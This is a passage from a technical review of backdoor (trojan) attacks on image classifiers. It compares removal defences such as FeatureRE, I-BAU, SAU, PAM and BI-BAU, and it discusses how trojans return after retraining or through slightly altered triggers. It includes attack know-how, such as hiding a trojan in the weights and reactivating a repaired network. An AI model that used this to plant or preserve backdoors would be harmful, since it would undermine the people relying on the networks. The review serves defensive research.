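Wang, Mei and colleagues extended the search to filters and warps in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022). They plotted the activations of six trojaned networks and found that the neurons most important to the trojan took similar values on most triggered images, whatever else was in the picture. Their method, FeatureRE, trains a second network to alter clean images while searching for a small group of neurons in the suspect network that respond almost identically to all the altered images. The alteration must be small, and the resulting activations must produce the target label.

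To remove the trojan, FeatureRE reverses the sign of those neurons' activations, so an activation of 6 becomes −6. With ten clean images per class, this reduced average attack success to 0.26% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

This repair depends on finding the trojan first, because otherwise the defender doesn't know which neurons to reverse. FeatureRE correctly classified networks as trojaned or clean 93% of the time on average. In one test on handwritten digits, it missed one of ten trojaned networks and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones.

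### Training against any harmful pattern

I-BAU, the method from Zeng and colleagues, doesn't need to find the attacker's trigger. It looks for any single pattern δ that causes errors when added to every clean image, and trains the network to withstand it. If θ stands for the network's weights and C limits the size of the pattern, the problem is

min over θ of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of (1/n) Σ loss(network_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

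Here, xᵢ and yᵢ are the n clean images and their correct labels. The inner part finds the pattern that does the most harm for any given weights, and the outer part looks for weights that keep this harm small.

Every image gets the same δ because a trigger has to work on many images. Adversarial training, the standard defence against small changes to an input, instead calculates a separate change for each image. I-BAU doesn't require the target label, because the search only looks for a δ that makes the correct labels less likely. An attacker who targets several classes therefore gains no obvious advantage.

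Neural Cleanse followed by unlearning is a special case of this formula, in which the defender finds a pattern and then trains against it as two separate tasks. Zeng and colleagues also tried alternating between the two, but over 20 runs the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically.

One problem with this simple approach is that changing the weights also changes which pattern does the most harm. I-BAU allows for this in each update by adding two quantities:

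effect of the weights on the loss, with δ fixed + (effect of the weights on δ) · (effect of δ on the loss)

Computing exactly how the weights affect δ would be impractical, so I-BAU approximates this effect using second derivatives, which measure how quickly the loss's slope changes.

With only 100 clean images, I-BAU still worked, while none of the six other defences gave acceptable results. The defender has to choose C without knowing the size of the trigger, but a large C had no noticeable effect on clean accuracy.

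The formula strictly covers only triggers that add the same limited pattern to every image. A warp moves pixels, so the change it makes depends on the image, and no single δ can reproduce it exactly. Training against δ might still weaken such a trojan. The mathematical guarantee for I-BAU's updates assumes that finding δ is a simply shaped problem with one best solution, which generally isn't true of deep networks.

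### Recent methods

Iwahana and colleagues reconstruct what a trigger does inside the network instead of what it looks like. They start from trigger-activated change, an earlier measure of how much each neuron contributes to a trojan. For each neuron, it is the average of

activation with the trigger − activation without it

In the toy example, adding the sticker to a stop sign changes neuron D by 6 when the trojan has its own neuron, and neuron B by 6 when the trojan shares one. The measure identifies the responsible neuron both times, but calculating the measure requires having the trigger.

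The researchers estimate it from clean images instead. Let hᵢ be the last hidden layer's activations for clean image i, and wⱼ the final layer's weights for label j. For each label k, they find the shortest vector s that satisfies

(w_k − wⱼ) · (hᵢ + s) ≥ 0, for every image i and every other label j

Adding s to any of the images' activations makes label k score at least as high as every other label, if the final layer's biases are left out. Finding s involves only the final layer, so standard software can find the best solution if there is one. Neural Cleanse has to search through a whole deep network and may settle on a poor answer.

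A trojan makes the target label easy to reach, so that label's vector should be unusually short. The researchers converted each vector's length to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies from the average. In a CIFAR-10 network with a patch trojan, the target label had a z-score of −2.35 and the next lowest was −0.44. The lowest in a clean network was −1.48. They flagged labels below −2.0 on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs but needed a limit of −3.5 on a dataset with 200 classes, where even a clean network had a label at −2.45.

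To remove the trojan, they fine-tune the network to give the right label for both the ordinary activations and the activations with the target label's vector added:

average of [ loss(hᵢ, yᵢ) + β · loss(hᵢ + s, yᵢ) ]

They found that this worked better than using the vector to choose neurons to delete.

The table shows some of their results, averaged over six trojans, with 5% of the training data available for the repair. Like I-BAU, SAU (2023) trains the network to resist harmful changes to its input, but it concentrates on changes that fool both the original network and the one being repaired.

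| Method | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success | Traffic signs, clean accuracy | Traffic signs, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.7% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 99.0% |
| Fine-pruning | 93.5% | 19.6% | 94.8% | 65.4% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 89.9% | 49.3% | 84.2% | 59.4% |
| FT-SAM | 92.9% | 2.0% | 94.6% | 34.1% |
| SAU | 90.0% | 1.1% | 92.9% | 0.1% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 92.2% | 2.4% | 93.9% | 2.4% |

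Iwahana and colleagues say that their method outperforms existing defences. On a score that combines attack suppression with retained accuracy, it did best on the 200-class dataset, but FT-SAM did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and SAU did slightly better on traffic signs. With a larger network, their method also did best on CIFAR-10. Its main advantage is consistency. FT-SAM's average for traffic signs, by contrast, includes a trojan that still worked on every triggered image.

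Adversarial neuron pruning did far worse here than in Wu and Wang's own tests, even with five times as much clean data. The two papers used partly different attacks, and the method is sensitive to its settings, so a defender shouldn't expect the original results on a new network.

The experiments in the table used one target label per network, and the z-score rule would be less reliable with more. Two short vectors lower the average and widen the spread, so with ten classes, two labels can't both have z-scores below −2.0. A defender who used this rule on CIFAR-10 would miss at least one of two target labels.

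Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, tested whether a defender who knows how a trigger changes a network's activations can remove the trojan by erasing that change. Yu compared the same images with and without the trigger, found the main directions in which their activations differed, and removed those directions from the network's activations. This worked well for a patch trigger but left attack success rates of 68% to 94% for three other triggers.

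His explanation is that erasing a direction may not change the scores enough. Suppose the target label leads the next-highest label by 10 points. If the edit lowers the target's score by 6 and raises the other label's by 2, the target still leads by 2. This may help explain why Iwahana and colleagues did better by retraining the network than by deleting neurons.

Yu's own method leaves the weights unchanged, so it is closer to screening inputs than to removal. It flags an image if its activations are far from the clean average, and replaces those activations with the average for clean images from outside the target class. This reduced average attack success for the four triggers to 7.1%. However, in the version he tested, all flagged images end up with identical activations and therefore get the same label. The network may no longer read a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign, but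 it won't necessarily recognise it as a stop sign.

The method is designed to flag about 10% of clean images too, and it treats them the same way. The defender also has to supply the target label. Yu reports that the method transferred to six of eight network designs but failed against attackers who trained the network to keep triggered activations close to clean ones.

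## Are visible triggers easier to remove from a trained network?

The removal methods in the previous section don't need any triggered images, so a trigger's visibility to people can matter only if it affects what the network learned. There are reasonable arguments both that a visible trigger makes the weights easier to repair and that it makes them harder to repair.

### Arguments in both directions

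Neural Cleanse searches for a small patch, so it should reconstruct a sticker more easily than a warp. A sticker also looks the same every time, so a few neurons may be enough to detect it, and a defender could prune those without much loss of accuracy.

On the other hand, a visible trigger is a strong signal. The network might learn it as firmly as it learns features like wheels or fur, using many neurons, so that small changes to the weights don't disturb it.

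A faint trigger needs more amplification. Suppose that adding a trigger changes an image by a distance d and raises the target label's score by s. Somewhere between the two images, the network's sensitivity must be at least

s / d

If two triggers must each raise the score by 6, and one changes the image by 3 while the other changes it by 0.3, the network needs a sensitivity of at least 2 for the first and 20 for the second. The neurons that amplify the second trigger this much may stand out. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* similarly conjectures that triggers with small pixel changes need more influential features inside the network.

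This argument has a gap, because ordinary networks are already very sensitive to certain faint patterns. An attacker who calculates such a pattern and uses it as the trigger may not have to add much sensitivity.

### Four triggers in the same kind of network

The same paper compared triggers on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with 5% of the training data poisoned. It applied nine removal methods to each network. The patch was 3×3 pixels, the blend mixed in random noise at a ratio of 0.2, and the warp was WaNet. The sample-specific trigger came from the input-aware attack, which uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image.

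The table gives the attack success rate after removal, with clean accuracy in brackets. The last row averages all nine methods, including four that the table doesn't list.

| Removal method | Patch | Blend | Warp | Sample-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (93.1%) | 100% (94.4%) | 99.4% (93.6%) | 97.1% (92.9%) |
| Fine-tuning | 44.0% (91.1%) | 99.6% (91.6%) | 1.0% (91.1%) | 2.2% (90.8%) |
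| Fine-pruning | 71.7% (92.4%) | 100% (93.1%) | 4.6% (93.0%) | 1.2% (92.0%) |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.1% (91.6%) | 0.3% (93.6%) | 0.5% (91.1%) | 0.7% (92.8%) |
| I-BAU | 76.0% (92.6%) | 8.8% (91.8%) | 0.8% (88.0%) | 15.7% (88.4%) |
| FT-SAM | 2.8% (92.0%) | 1.7% (92.5%) | 1.0% (90.9%) | 2.9% (92.2%) |
| Average of nine | 31.6% (90.7%) | 52.1% (92.5%) | 2.0% (91.2%) | 2.8% (91.3%) |

The patch and the blend were much harder to remove than the other two triggers. Plain fine-tuning almost eliminated the warp but left the blend almost intact. Clean accuracy differed little on average, although I-BAU lowered it by 5.6 points for the warp and only half a point for the patch. The removal method mattered as much as the trigger, since adversarial neuron pruning and FT-SAM reduced all four to below 3%.

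The paper counts patches and blends as visible and the other two triggers as invisible, so by its own classification visible triggers were harder to remove. But in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) classify the blend as invisible and the input-aware trigger as visible. The input-aware attack has no constraint to keep its trigger faint, and their image-quality measurements showed a large difference between the original and triggered images.

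The blended noise could count as either hard or easy to see. Chen, Liu and colleagues found similar noise hard to notice, but people caught nearly all the blended images in Nguyen and Tran's test. If we count the noise as hard to see and the input-aware trigger as easy to see, each group contains one trigger that survived well and one that nearly every method removed, so the table shows no clear effect of visibility.

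### Why the warp and the sample-specific trigger might be fragile

The warp and the input-aware trigger are also alike in that the attacker controls the training and the change to the pixels depends on the image. The patch and the blend use the same pattern every time. A network may need more complicated features to recognise a trigger that changes, and those features may be easier to disrupt.

Measurements by Wu and colleagues give this idea some support. They estimated how steeply the loss on triggered images rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If the loss rises steeply, a small change to the weights could break the trojan. The rise was gentler for several constant triggers, including stripes, than for clean images. It could be very steep for sample-specific triggers, among which they include WaNet.

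The patch was an exception, with a steep rise even though it never changes. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network may have a path of unusually strong activations for the patch. This fits the argument that a patch depends on a few neurons, in which case patches should be easy to remove. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether steepness predicts the result of removal, so the connection is only a hypothesis.

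### Do other comparisons agree?

Iwahana and colleagues tested nine removal methods, including their own, on ResNet-18 networks trained with 10% of the data poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after removal averaged 38.8% for the patch trigger, 30.2% for the blend, 31.0% for the warp and 2.3% for the input-aware trigger. On traffic signs, the averages were 67.0%, 60.3%, 22.8% and 13.8%, respectively.

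In the traffic-sign results, as in the table above, the patch and the blend survived best. On CIFAR-10, the warp did not appear easier to remove, because three of the nine methods failed badly against it. One of those three left the trojan working on every triggered image and also reduced clean accuracy to 10.2%, about the level of random guessing. The other six methods reduced the warp's success rate to 2.2% or less.

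The two papers report very different results for some combinations of defense and trigger. Adversarial neuron pruning reduced the blend to 0.3% in the table but left it at 91.1% in the tests by Iwahana and colleagues. Fine-pruning left the blend at 100% in the table but reduced it to 14.0% in their tests. On traffic signs, FT-SAM reduced the patch to 0.5% in one paper but didn't weaken it at all in the other. The experiments differed in how much data was poisoned and sometimes in how much clean data the defender had, so one result for one trigger is weak evidence about the effect of visibility.

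Both papers do agree about the input-aware trigger on CIFAR-10. In all 18 tests, it worked on at most 15.7% of images after cleaning. According to Wu and colleagues' measurements, people can often see this trigger clearly.

The order changed again on larger photographs. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* tested three cleaning methods on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. The warp survived best, with an average success rate of 49.2%, compared with 33.5% for the input-aware trigger, 31.0% for the patch and 18.2% for the blend. FT-SAM still reduced all four to below 3%, but a pruning method that needs no clean data left the warp at 99.8%. The network design changed along with the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show which of them changed the order.

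Wu and colleagues' own benchmark covers far more combinations. In each setting they tested 12 attacks against 16 defences, some of which clean the training data instead of the network. They combined the two goals of a defence into one score:

[(fall in attack success) − (fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

Both falls are fractions between 0 and 1, and a rise counts as a fall of zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 91% scores 0.965.

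At a 5% poisoning rate, most defences scored well against the patch and poorly against the blend on all four datasets. Wu and colleagues call the patch visible and the blend invisible, so their result seems to support the claim that visible triggers are easier to remove. If both triggers count as visible, however, it shows that visible triggers can be either easy or hard to remove.

### Attention distillation and the amount of poison

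Attention distillation, which trains the network to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, wasn't among the nine methods in the table. Wu and colleagues found that weak imitation failed to remove the blend, while strong imitation severely reduced clean accuracy.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared distillation and other defences across several networks and poisoning rates. On handwritten digits, distillation worked about equally well against patches, blends and warps. It reduced attack success to between about 10% and 18%, with clean accuracy of at least 92%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, it could reduce the success of localised or additive triggers, such as patches and blends, to 1% or less, but the average success rate across all the attacks was about 25%.

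Comparing triggers at a single poisoning rate can also be misleading, because a trigger that seems hard to remove at 5% may be easy to remove at 10%. Wu and colleagues tried five rates, from 0.1% to 10%. With fine-tuning, fine-pruning, distillation and Neural Cleanse alike, the attack success left after removal first rose as the poisoning rate increased, then fell sharply.

They examined this for the label-consistent attack, in which the poisoned images have correct labels. Before removal, the network trained with 5% poison correctly classified 99% of the clean images set aside for fine-tuning, compared with only 92% for the network trained with 10% poison. Fine-tuning therefore had more errors to correct in the second network and probably changed its weights more. If the dataset was CIFAR-10, as in their other tests of the attack, 10% poison with correct labels would mean altering every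 training image in the target class. The second network might then have been less accurate because it had no clean examples of that class to learn from.

### Triggers that people can't see

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* tested 12 existing attacks, several of which hide the trigger from people. It counted an attack as failed if its success rate fell below 60%. By this standard, every attack failed against at least one method that changes the weights. FT-SAM did best, leaving no attack with a success rate above 24%.

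However, some faint triggers survived most of the other methods. The table gives the average attack success across all nine methods for five attacks with small or hard-to-see changes. The fifth, Grond, is the paper's own attack. In it, the attacker also controls the training and limits how much the trojan stands out in the weights.

| Attack | Trigger | Average success after removal |
|---|---|---|
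| WaNet | Slight warp | 2.0% |
| BppAttack | Fewer colours | 7.8% |
| AdvDoor | Calculated faint pattern | 51.7% |
| Narcissus | Calculated faint pattern, correct labels | 73.2% |
| Grond | Calculated faint pattern, correct labels | 92.7% |

A hidden trigger can therefore be among the easiest or the hardest to remove. The three that survived best all use patterns calculated to exploit features that a network associates with the target class. This fits the gap in the amplification argument, because such a pattern moves even an unpoisoned network towards the target label.

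Another of the paper's experiments compared three equally faint triggers, which could change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Each network was trained in the same way. Random noise did not work as a trigger, succeeding only 1.3% of the time before any removal. A pattern calculated separately for each image had a success rate of 69.3%, which FT-SAM reduced to 24.6%. A single calculated pattern used on every image had a success rate of 98.0%, which was still 80.1% after FT-SAM. The pattern's content and whether it stayed the same across images therefore made a large difference, even under the same limit on pixel changes.

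The attacker's control over training can matter even more. In another network design, FT-SAM reduced the success rate of a trojan with the constant pattern from 96.8% to 2.4%. A second attack used the same pattern, so its images looked just as normal, but it also hid the trojan in the weights. Its success rate was still 92.0% after FT-SAM.

The paper also tested whether the ordinary trojans could be separated from the network's normal work. It deleted the neurons whose activations changed most when the trigger was added. A defender without the trigger couldn't identify these neurons. For each of the ten ordinary attacks tested, deleting the neurons above some cut-off removed the trojan and kept clean accuracy high. With Grond, deleting those neurons also damaged clean accuracy.

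This is evidence against the idea that patches and blends survive because they are closely tied to the network's ordinary features. The neurons involved could be separated from the rest, but methods such as fine-pruning didn't reliably find them. The same evidence also weakens the explanation that faint triggers are easier to remove because only they depend on prominent neurons.

### What defences were designed to remove

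Visible triggers may have a reputation for being easier to remove partly because of how researchers test defences. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defence papers published between 2018 and 2025 and found that most evaluations used simple, visible patches. The most common attacks were the stop-sign-style patch and the blend, both from 2017, and the newest of the five most common dated from 2021. Only nine papers reported how stealthy their attacks were.

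The datasets were similarly narrow. More than 73% of the defences were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, while about 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet collection. The review's introduction says that these defences were evaluated on the two small datasets, but its conclusion says that they were evaluated only on those two. The summary figures don't show whether this second, much stronger claim is right.

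This creates a selection effect. Because a patch is the standard test, a defence that can't remove one is unlikely to be published, but a defence that can't remove a warp may be published without being tested on one. Published success rates would then make visible triggers look easy to remove even if they were inherently no easier to remove than invisible ones. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small patch, is a clear example of a defence whose design fits the test.

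But selection doesn't explain why patches survived some methods. On CIFAR-10, the most common test dataset, I-BAU left the patch working on 76.0% of images and removed the warp almost completely. If the only bias were towards the most familiar trigger, we would expect the opposite. Abad and colleagues also found that methods can fail in cases that seem easy, such as a defence that left an ordinary patch with a 93.8% success rate on CIFAR-100.

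The researchers ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks and found that the dataset often mattered more than the trigger. On ImageNet, distillation and I-BAU reduced clean accuracy to nearly zero, whatever the network design. A low attack success rate is of little use if the network can no longer classify ordinary photographs. The researchers used each method's default settings and acknowledge that this may have made some methods look worse than they are, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger may have no better way to choose settings.

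Attack success can also vary by chance from one run to the next. When Abad and colleagues repeated the same patch experiment ten times on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. The other papers compare trigger types using a single figure for each combination of attack and method, with no measure of how much it varies. Some of the large gaps between a patch and a warp might therefore shrink or reverse if the researchers trained the networks again.

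## Does a removed trojan stay removed, and what does removal cost?

Removal experiments usually report the attack success rate and the clean accuracy after the repair. Both can be misleading, because a trigger that has stopped working may work again after a little more training or a small change to its pattern, and some of the lost accuracy may have nothing to do with the trojan.

### One score for two goals

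TrojAI combined the two numbers into a score called fidelity. Reese and colleagues define it as the fractional fall in attack success multiplied by the fraction of clean accuracy kept:

fidelity = [(attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before] × [accuracy after / accuracy before]

Suppose a repair cuts attack success from 0.95 to 0.05 and clean accuracy from 0.90 to 0.86. It has removed 0.947 of the attack success and kept 0.956 of the clean accuracy, so its fidelity, the product of the two, is about 0.91. A repair that stopped the trigger completely but lowered accuracy to 0.815 would get the same score, so fidelity doesn't show which of the two goals a method missed.

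In the programme's June 2024 round for image networks, a method that pruned weights had a fidelity of 0.52. A method that corrects the network's activations at run time scored much higher, at 0.94 according to the text of the programme's final report and 0.97 according to a table in it. Correcting activations can stop a trigger without removing the trojan from the weights. Fidelity only measures how often the tested trigger still works, so a high score doesn't show that the trojan was removed.

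### What a defence costs a clean network

Fidelity also treats all lost accuracy as the price of removing the trojan, but pruning or fine-tuning can make any network less accurate. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, measure this by running the same defence on a "never-poisoned twin". The twin has the same design, training settings and random seed as the trojaned network. In most of their tests it also had ten poisoned images, because the software doesn't accept zero, but they used a twin only if the trigger worked on less than 5% of images. The tare, named after the weight of an empty container, is

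tare = twin's accuracy before the defence − twin's accuracy after it

On CIFAR-10 networks with a patch trojan, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.01 percentage points, compared with 0.13 for the clean twin. SAU lowered the trojaned network's accuracy by 1.39 points and the clean twin's by 2.70. The usual figure, the drop on the trojaned network, would therefore understate how much accuracy SAU takes from a network that turns out to be clean. I-BAU lowered the clean twin's accuracy by 5.70 points.

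This matters to an owner who is deciding whether to treat every network or only suspicious ones. If a network has a trojan with probability p, the expected cost of treating it is

(1 − p) × tare + p × cost on a trojaned network

If one network in ten has a trojan like this one, the expected loss is about 0.2 points for fine-tuning and 2.6 for SAU. The loss also depends on how much clean data the defender has. After fine-pruning, a clean network lost 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and 0.28 points with all of it.

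Some published results show a defence improving accuracy. Training normally takes smaller steps towards the end, which makes the network more accurate. Xu, Xu and Zhu found that BackdoorBench's settings for three attacks, including WaNet and the input-aware attack, put the first reduction in step size at the point where training stopped, so the steps never got smaller. Fine-tuning these networks then supplied some of the training they had missed. Under those settings, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and attention distillation raised the accuracy of WaNet's twin by an average of 1.84 points. When the researchers corrected only the step-size schedule, the same methods lowered it by 0.78 points.

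The schedule also affected how often removal worked, which makes visible and faint triggers harder to compare. The table shows how often the same three methods reduced attack success to 5% or less.

| Training schedule | Patch | Warp |
|---|---|---|
| Steps never get smaller | 15 of 33 tests | 21 of 24 tests |
| Steps get smaller | 33 of 33 tests | 33 of 33 tests |

On the poorly trained networks, the visible patch was harder to remove than the faint warp. With the better training schedule, the difference disappeared. Even on well-trained networks, however, the three methods succeeded in only one of 69 tests on four other triggers, including the blend.

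### Trojans that return after more training

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether a low attack success rate means the trojan is gone. They briefly trained repaired networks on a small set of images that included a few poisoned ones. A network that never had the trojan shouldn't learn it from so little training, so a rapid return suggests the repair left part of the trojan in place.

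None of the ordinary removal methods tested kept the trojan from returning after the extra training. Adversarial neuron pruning and FST, a fine-tuning method that resets the final layer, were among the best at reducing attack success initially, but the average recovery in attack success was about 82% for pruning and 85% for FST. Networks that had never had the trojan kept a low attack success rate after the same training.

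Attack success also stayed low in networks that the researchers had repaired with real triggered images and correct labels, much as Chen and colleagues did when they relabelled poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, it averaged 1.3% after this repair and 2.2% after the extra training. Lasting removal therefore seems possible for these trojans, but it required the real trigger, which a defender with only a finished network doesn't have.

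An outside attacker usually can't retrain somebody else's network, so the result is more worrying for a company that repairs a downloaded network and then adapts it with new data. A small amount of poison in that data might restore the trojan. Min and colleagues also tested an attack that leaves the repaired network unchanged and slightly alters the triggered images. It raised attack success by an average of 66 points across five removal methods but had little effect on clean networks.

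### Triggers that work after a small change

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) also changed the trigger slightly after the repair in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, and averaged their results over seven trojans in CIFAR-10 networks. The last two columns of the table separate attackers who can see the repaired network's weights from those who can only send it images and read its scores.

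| Removal method | Original trigger | Altered trigger, weights known | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| Attention distillation | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

Small calculated changes can also fool networks that never had a trojan, so these numbers don't prove that the trojans were still there. In the paper's control test on clean CIFAR-10 networks, the same attacks succeeded 85.0% of the time when the attacker knew the weights and 57.0% when the attacker could only query the network. The averages for repaired networks were 93.9% and 59.9%. Most of the success on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from this ordinary weakness. With queries only, three of the six methods left networks that were harder to fool than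 clean ones.

The difference was larger on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. When the attacker knew the weights, the attack succeeded on 71.0% of images against repaired networks and 39.8% against clean ones. This larger difference is better evidence that part of the trojan remained.

The researchers also looked for remains inside the network. They took the neurons that the trigger affects most and measured how similarly they respond to triggered images in different networks. If S is the similarity between two networks, with 1 for identical responses, their backdoor existence coefficient is

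average over layers of [S(repaired, trojaned) − S(clean, trojaned)] / [1 − S(clean, trojaned)]

The coefficient is 1 if a repaired network responds like the trojaned network and 0 if it responds like a clean one. FST had a notably high coefficient, even though the original trigger almost never worked. We would expect this if resetting the final layer leaves the neurons that detect the trigger but cuts their link to the target label. I-BAU, FT-SAM and SAU had lower coefficients. A defender can't use this measure as a test, because it requires triggered images and a clean network for comparison.

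Adding random noise to every input is one possible defense against altered triggers. When Zhu, Liang and Wu tried it, light noise made little difference. The heaviest noise lowered clean accuracy to between 67% and 70%, and the attack still worked on 57% to 75% of images.

### Does a trojan have only one trigger?

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that removing the known trigger can leave the trojan in place, because other patterns have the same effect inside the network. They compared the average activations of images with and without the trigger to find the direction in which the trigger shifts activations. In a network with a patch trojan, shifting clean images' activations in that direction raised the average probability of the target label from about 7% to nearly 100%. Any other pattern that shifts activations the same way should also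 activate the trojan, and the researchers call such patterns alternative triggers.

They then repaired CIFAR-10 networks with attention distillation and with BAN, a method that fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons, testing each method on four trojans. After the repair, the original triggers worked on 8% to 21% of images, where chance is about 10%, but alternative triggers worked on 63% to 87%.

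Training the network to ignore an alternative trigger didn't solve the problem either. On CIFAR-10, new alternative triggers still worked on at least 95% of images for the patch, blend and warp trojans. The input-aware trojan was an exception when triggers could make only small changes to the image, but larger changes often worked.

If these patterns really use the trojan, an attacker who puts a visible trigger in the training data doesn't have to show a visible one later. A network that learned a white square might respond to a faint pattern across the whole image. It is unclear how faint the alternative patterns are, because they were hard to notice by one measure of visual similarity but changed the image far more than the patch did by another.

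The evidence also lacks an important control, because Abad and colleagues report no search for alternative triggers on clean networks. They showed only that the original triggers don't work on those networks. Results from Zhu, Liang and Wu suggest that a search would often succeed. Abad and colleagues also found that a standard attack that ignored the trojan's direction produced patterns with comparable success and similar internal effects. They take this as a sign that many different patterns can activate the trojan, but it also makes a surviving trojan harder to distinguish from the natural weaknesses of an image classifier. Their claimed proof that alternative triggers are inevitable assumes that the original trigger moves most images' activations in much the same direction, which may not be true of every trojan.

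### Why a repair can be incomplete

Min and colleagues suggest that most methods stop too early. Training can reach weights where the trigger no longer works but which are still close to those of the trojaned network. To test this, they mixed the two sets of weights:

mixed weights = (1 − t) × trojaned weights + t × repaired weights

At t = 1 the network is fully repaired, and at t = 0 it is the original trojaned network. For most methods, attack success had risen above 20% by the time t fell below 0.5. With the repair that used real triggered images, it was still at most 2% at that point and didn't rise much until the trojaned weights made up more than 80% of the mixture.

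Their own method, path-aware minimization (PAM), tries to move the network further away. If W₀ is the trojaned network's weights and W the current ones, it minimises the loss at

W + ρ × (W₀ − W) / ‖W₀ − W‖

PAM corrects errors at a point a distance ρ back from the repaired network towards the trojaned one, where the trojan is stronger. This pushes the repaired network further from the trojan than correcting only the few errors it makes itself would. PAM uses reconstructed triggers, so the defender doesn't need real ones.

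In the researchers' tests on CIFAR-10, attack success averaged 2.2% after PAM and rose to 4.6% after the extra training that had restored other trojans. On Tiny ImageNet it rose from 1.6% to 7.5%, although the researchers write in the paper's text that the average stayed below 4.5% on all three datasets. They used different values of ρ for different triggers on CIFAR-10, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to choose ρ by watching clean accuracy, as the researchers recommend.

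*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses catastrophic forgetting to explain why trojan removal fails. Catastrophic forgetting happens when a network learns a new task and loses an older one, and the loss is greater when the tasks are more alike. Researchers usually try to prevent this, but here the goal is to make the network forget the trojan. The paper treats the clean task, the trojan and the repair as three tasks learned in turn. Removal is complete if the final network gives the same outputs as a network that learned only the clean task, for both clean and triggered images.

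To remove a trojan without reducing clean accuracy, the repair should change the weights in the opposite direction to the trojan and at right angles to the clean task. A repair that trains on patterns unlike the trigger mostly changes other weights, so the trojan can survive. If the trojan shares features with the clean task, no repair can satisfy both conditions, and removing the trojan thoroughly will reduce clean accuracy. This analysis approximates the network as a linear function of its weights, so it is more useful for designing a repair method than for guaranteeing that one will work.

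### Defences tested against reactivation

Zhu, Wei and colleagues propose a method called BI-BAU. It searches for altered images that keep the main features of the original object but get the target label from the trojaned network, then trains the network to label them correctly. It repeats the search as the network changes. One version can be used without knowing the target label.

They compared this version with other methods on ten trojans in CIFAR-10 networks. In the table, the first attack success column shows how often the original trigger worked after the repair, and the remaining columns show how often it worked after brief retraining with some poisoned images. BTI-DBF is the trigger-reconstruction method that PAM relies on.

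| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success, average | After retraining, average | After retraining, patch | After retraining, blend | After retraining, warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% | 96.9% | 45.2% | 96.1% |
| BTI-DBF | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% | 88.6% | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% | 3.6% | 27.5% | 6.9% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% | 58.1% | 20.0% | 19.4% |
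| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 3.6% | 4.3% | 12.8% |
| Real triggered images | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Attack success averaged 97.0% before any repair. SAU reduced it by 89% in relative terms, but after retraining the reduction was only 20%. BI-BAU's reduction went from 96% to 87%, close to the result for a defender with real triggered images.

A trigger's visibility didn't predict whether its trojan would return. The visible patch and the faint warp both returned almost completely after SAU, and neither did after adversarial neuron pruning. The patch returned much more often than the warp after PAM, but slightly less often after BI-BAU.

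PAM also did much worse here than in its inventors' tests, where the patch worked on only 3.9% of images after retraining. Because the newer paper promotes a rival method, an independent comparison would be useful, especially for BI-BAU.

BI-BAU lowered clean accuracy by about six points on average. With a vision transformer, a more recent kind of image network, a patch trojan's attack success returned to 55.0% after retraining. Even repairs that used real triggered images didn't always last. For Refool, whose trigger imitates a reflection in glass, attack success rose from 2.6% after the repair to 70.8% after retraining.

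### Guarantees and their limits

These tests show only that a repair survived the attacks the testers tried. A certified defence instead gives a mathematical guarantee against every attack within a stated limit.

One way to guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples can't change an answer is to divide the training set into many separate parts, train one network on each, and let the networks vote. Each poisoned example falls into only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 70 of 100 networks label an image "stop" and 20 label it "speed limit". Switching one vote from "stop" to "speed limit" shrinks the lead by two, so 24 poisoned examples could reduce it only to 46 against 44. The answer would therefore be the same without those 24 examples, whatever the trigger looks like.

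However, the attack on face recognition described earlier used 115 poisoned examples, and many of the attacks on CIFAR-10 used thousands. Voting among more networks can tolerate more poisoned examples, but each network then learns from fewer images and is likely to be less accurate. Splitting CIFAR-10 into 100 parts would leave each network with only 500 images. Like other defences that work on the training set, voting can't repair a network from a malicious supplier.

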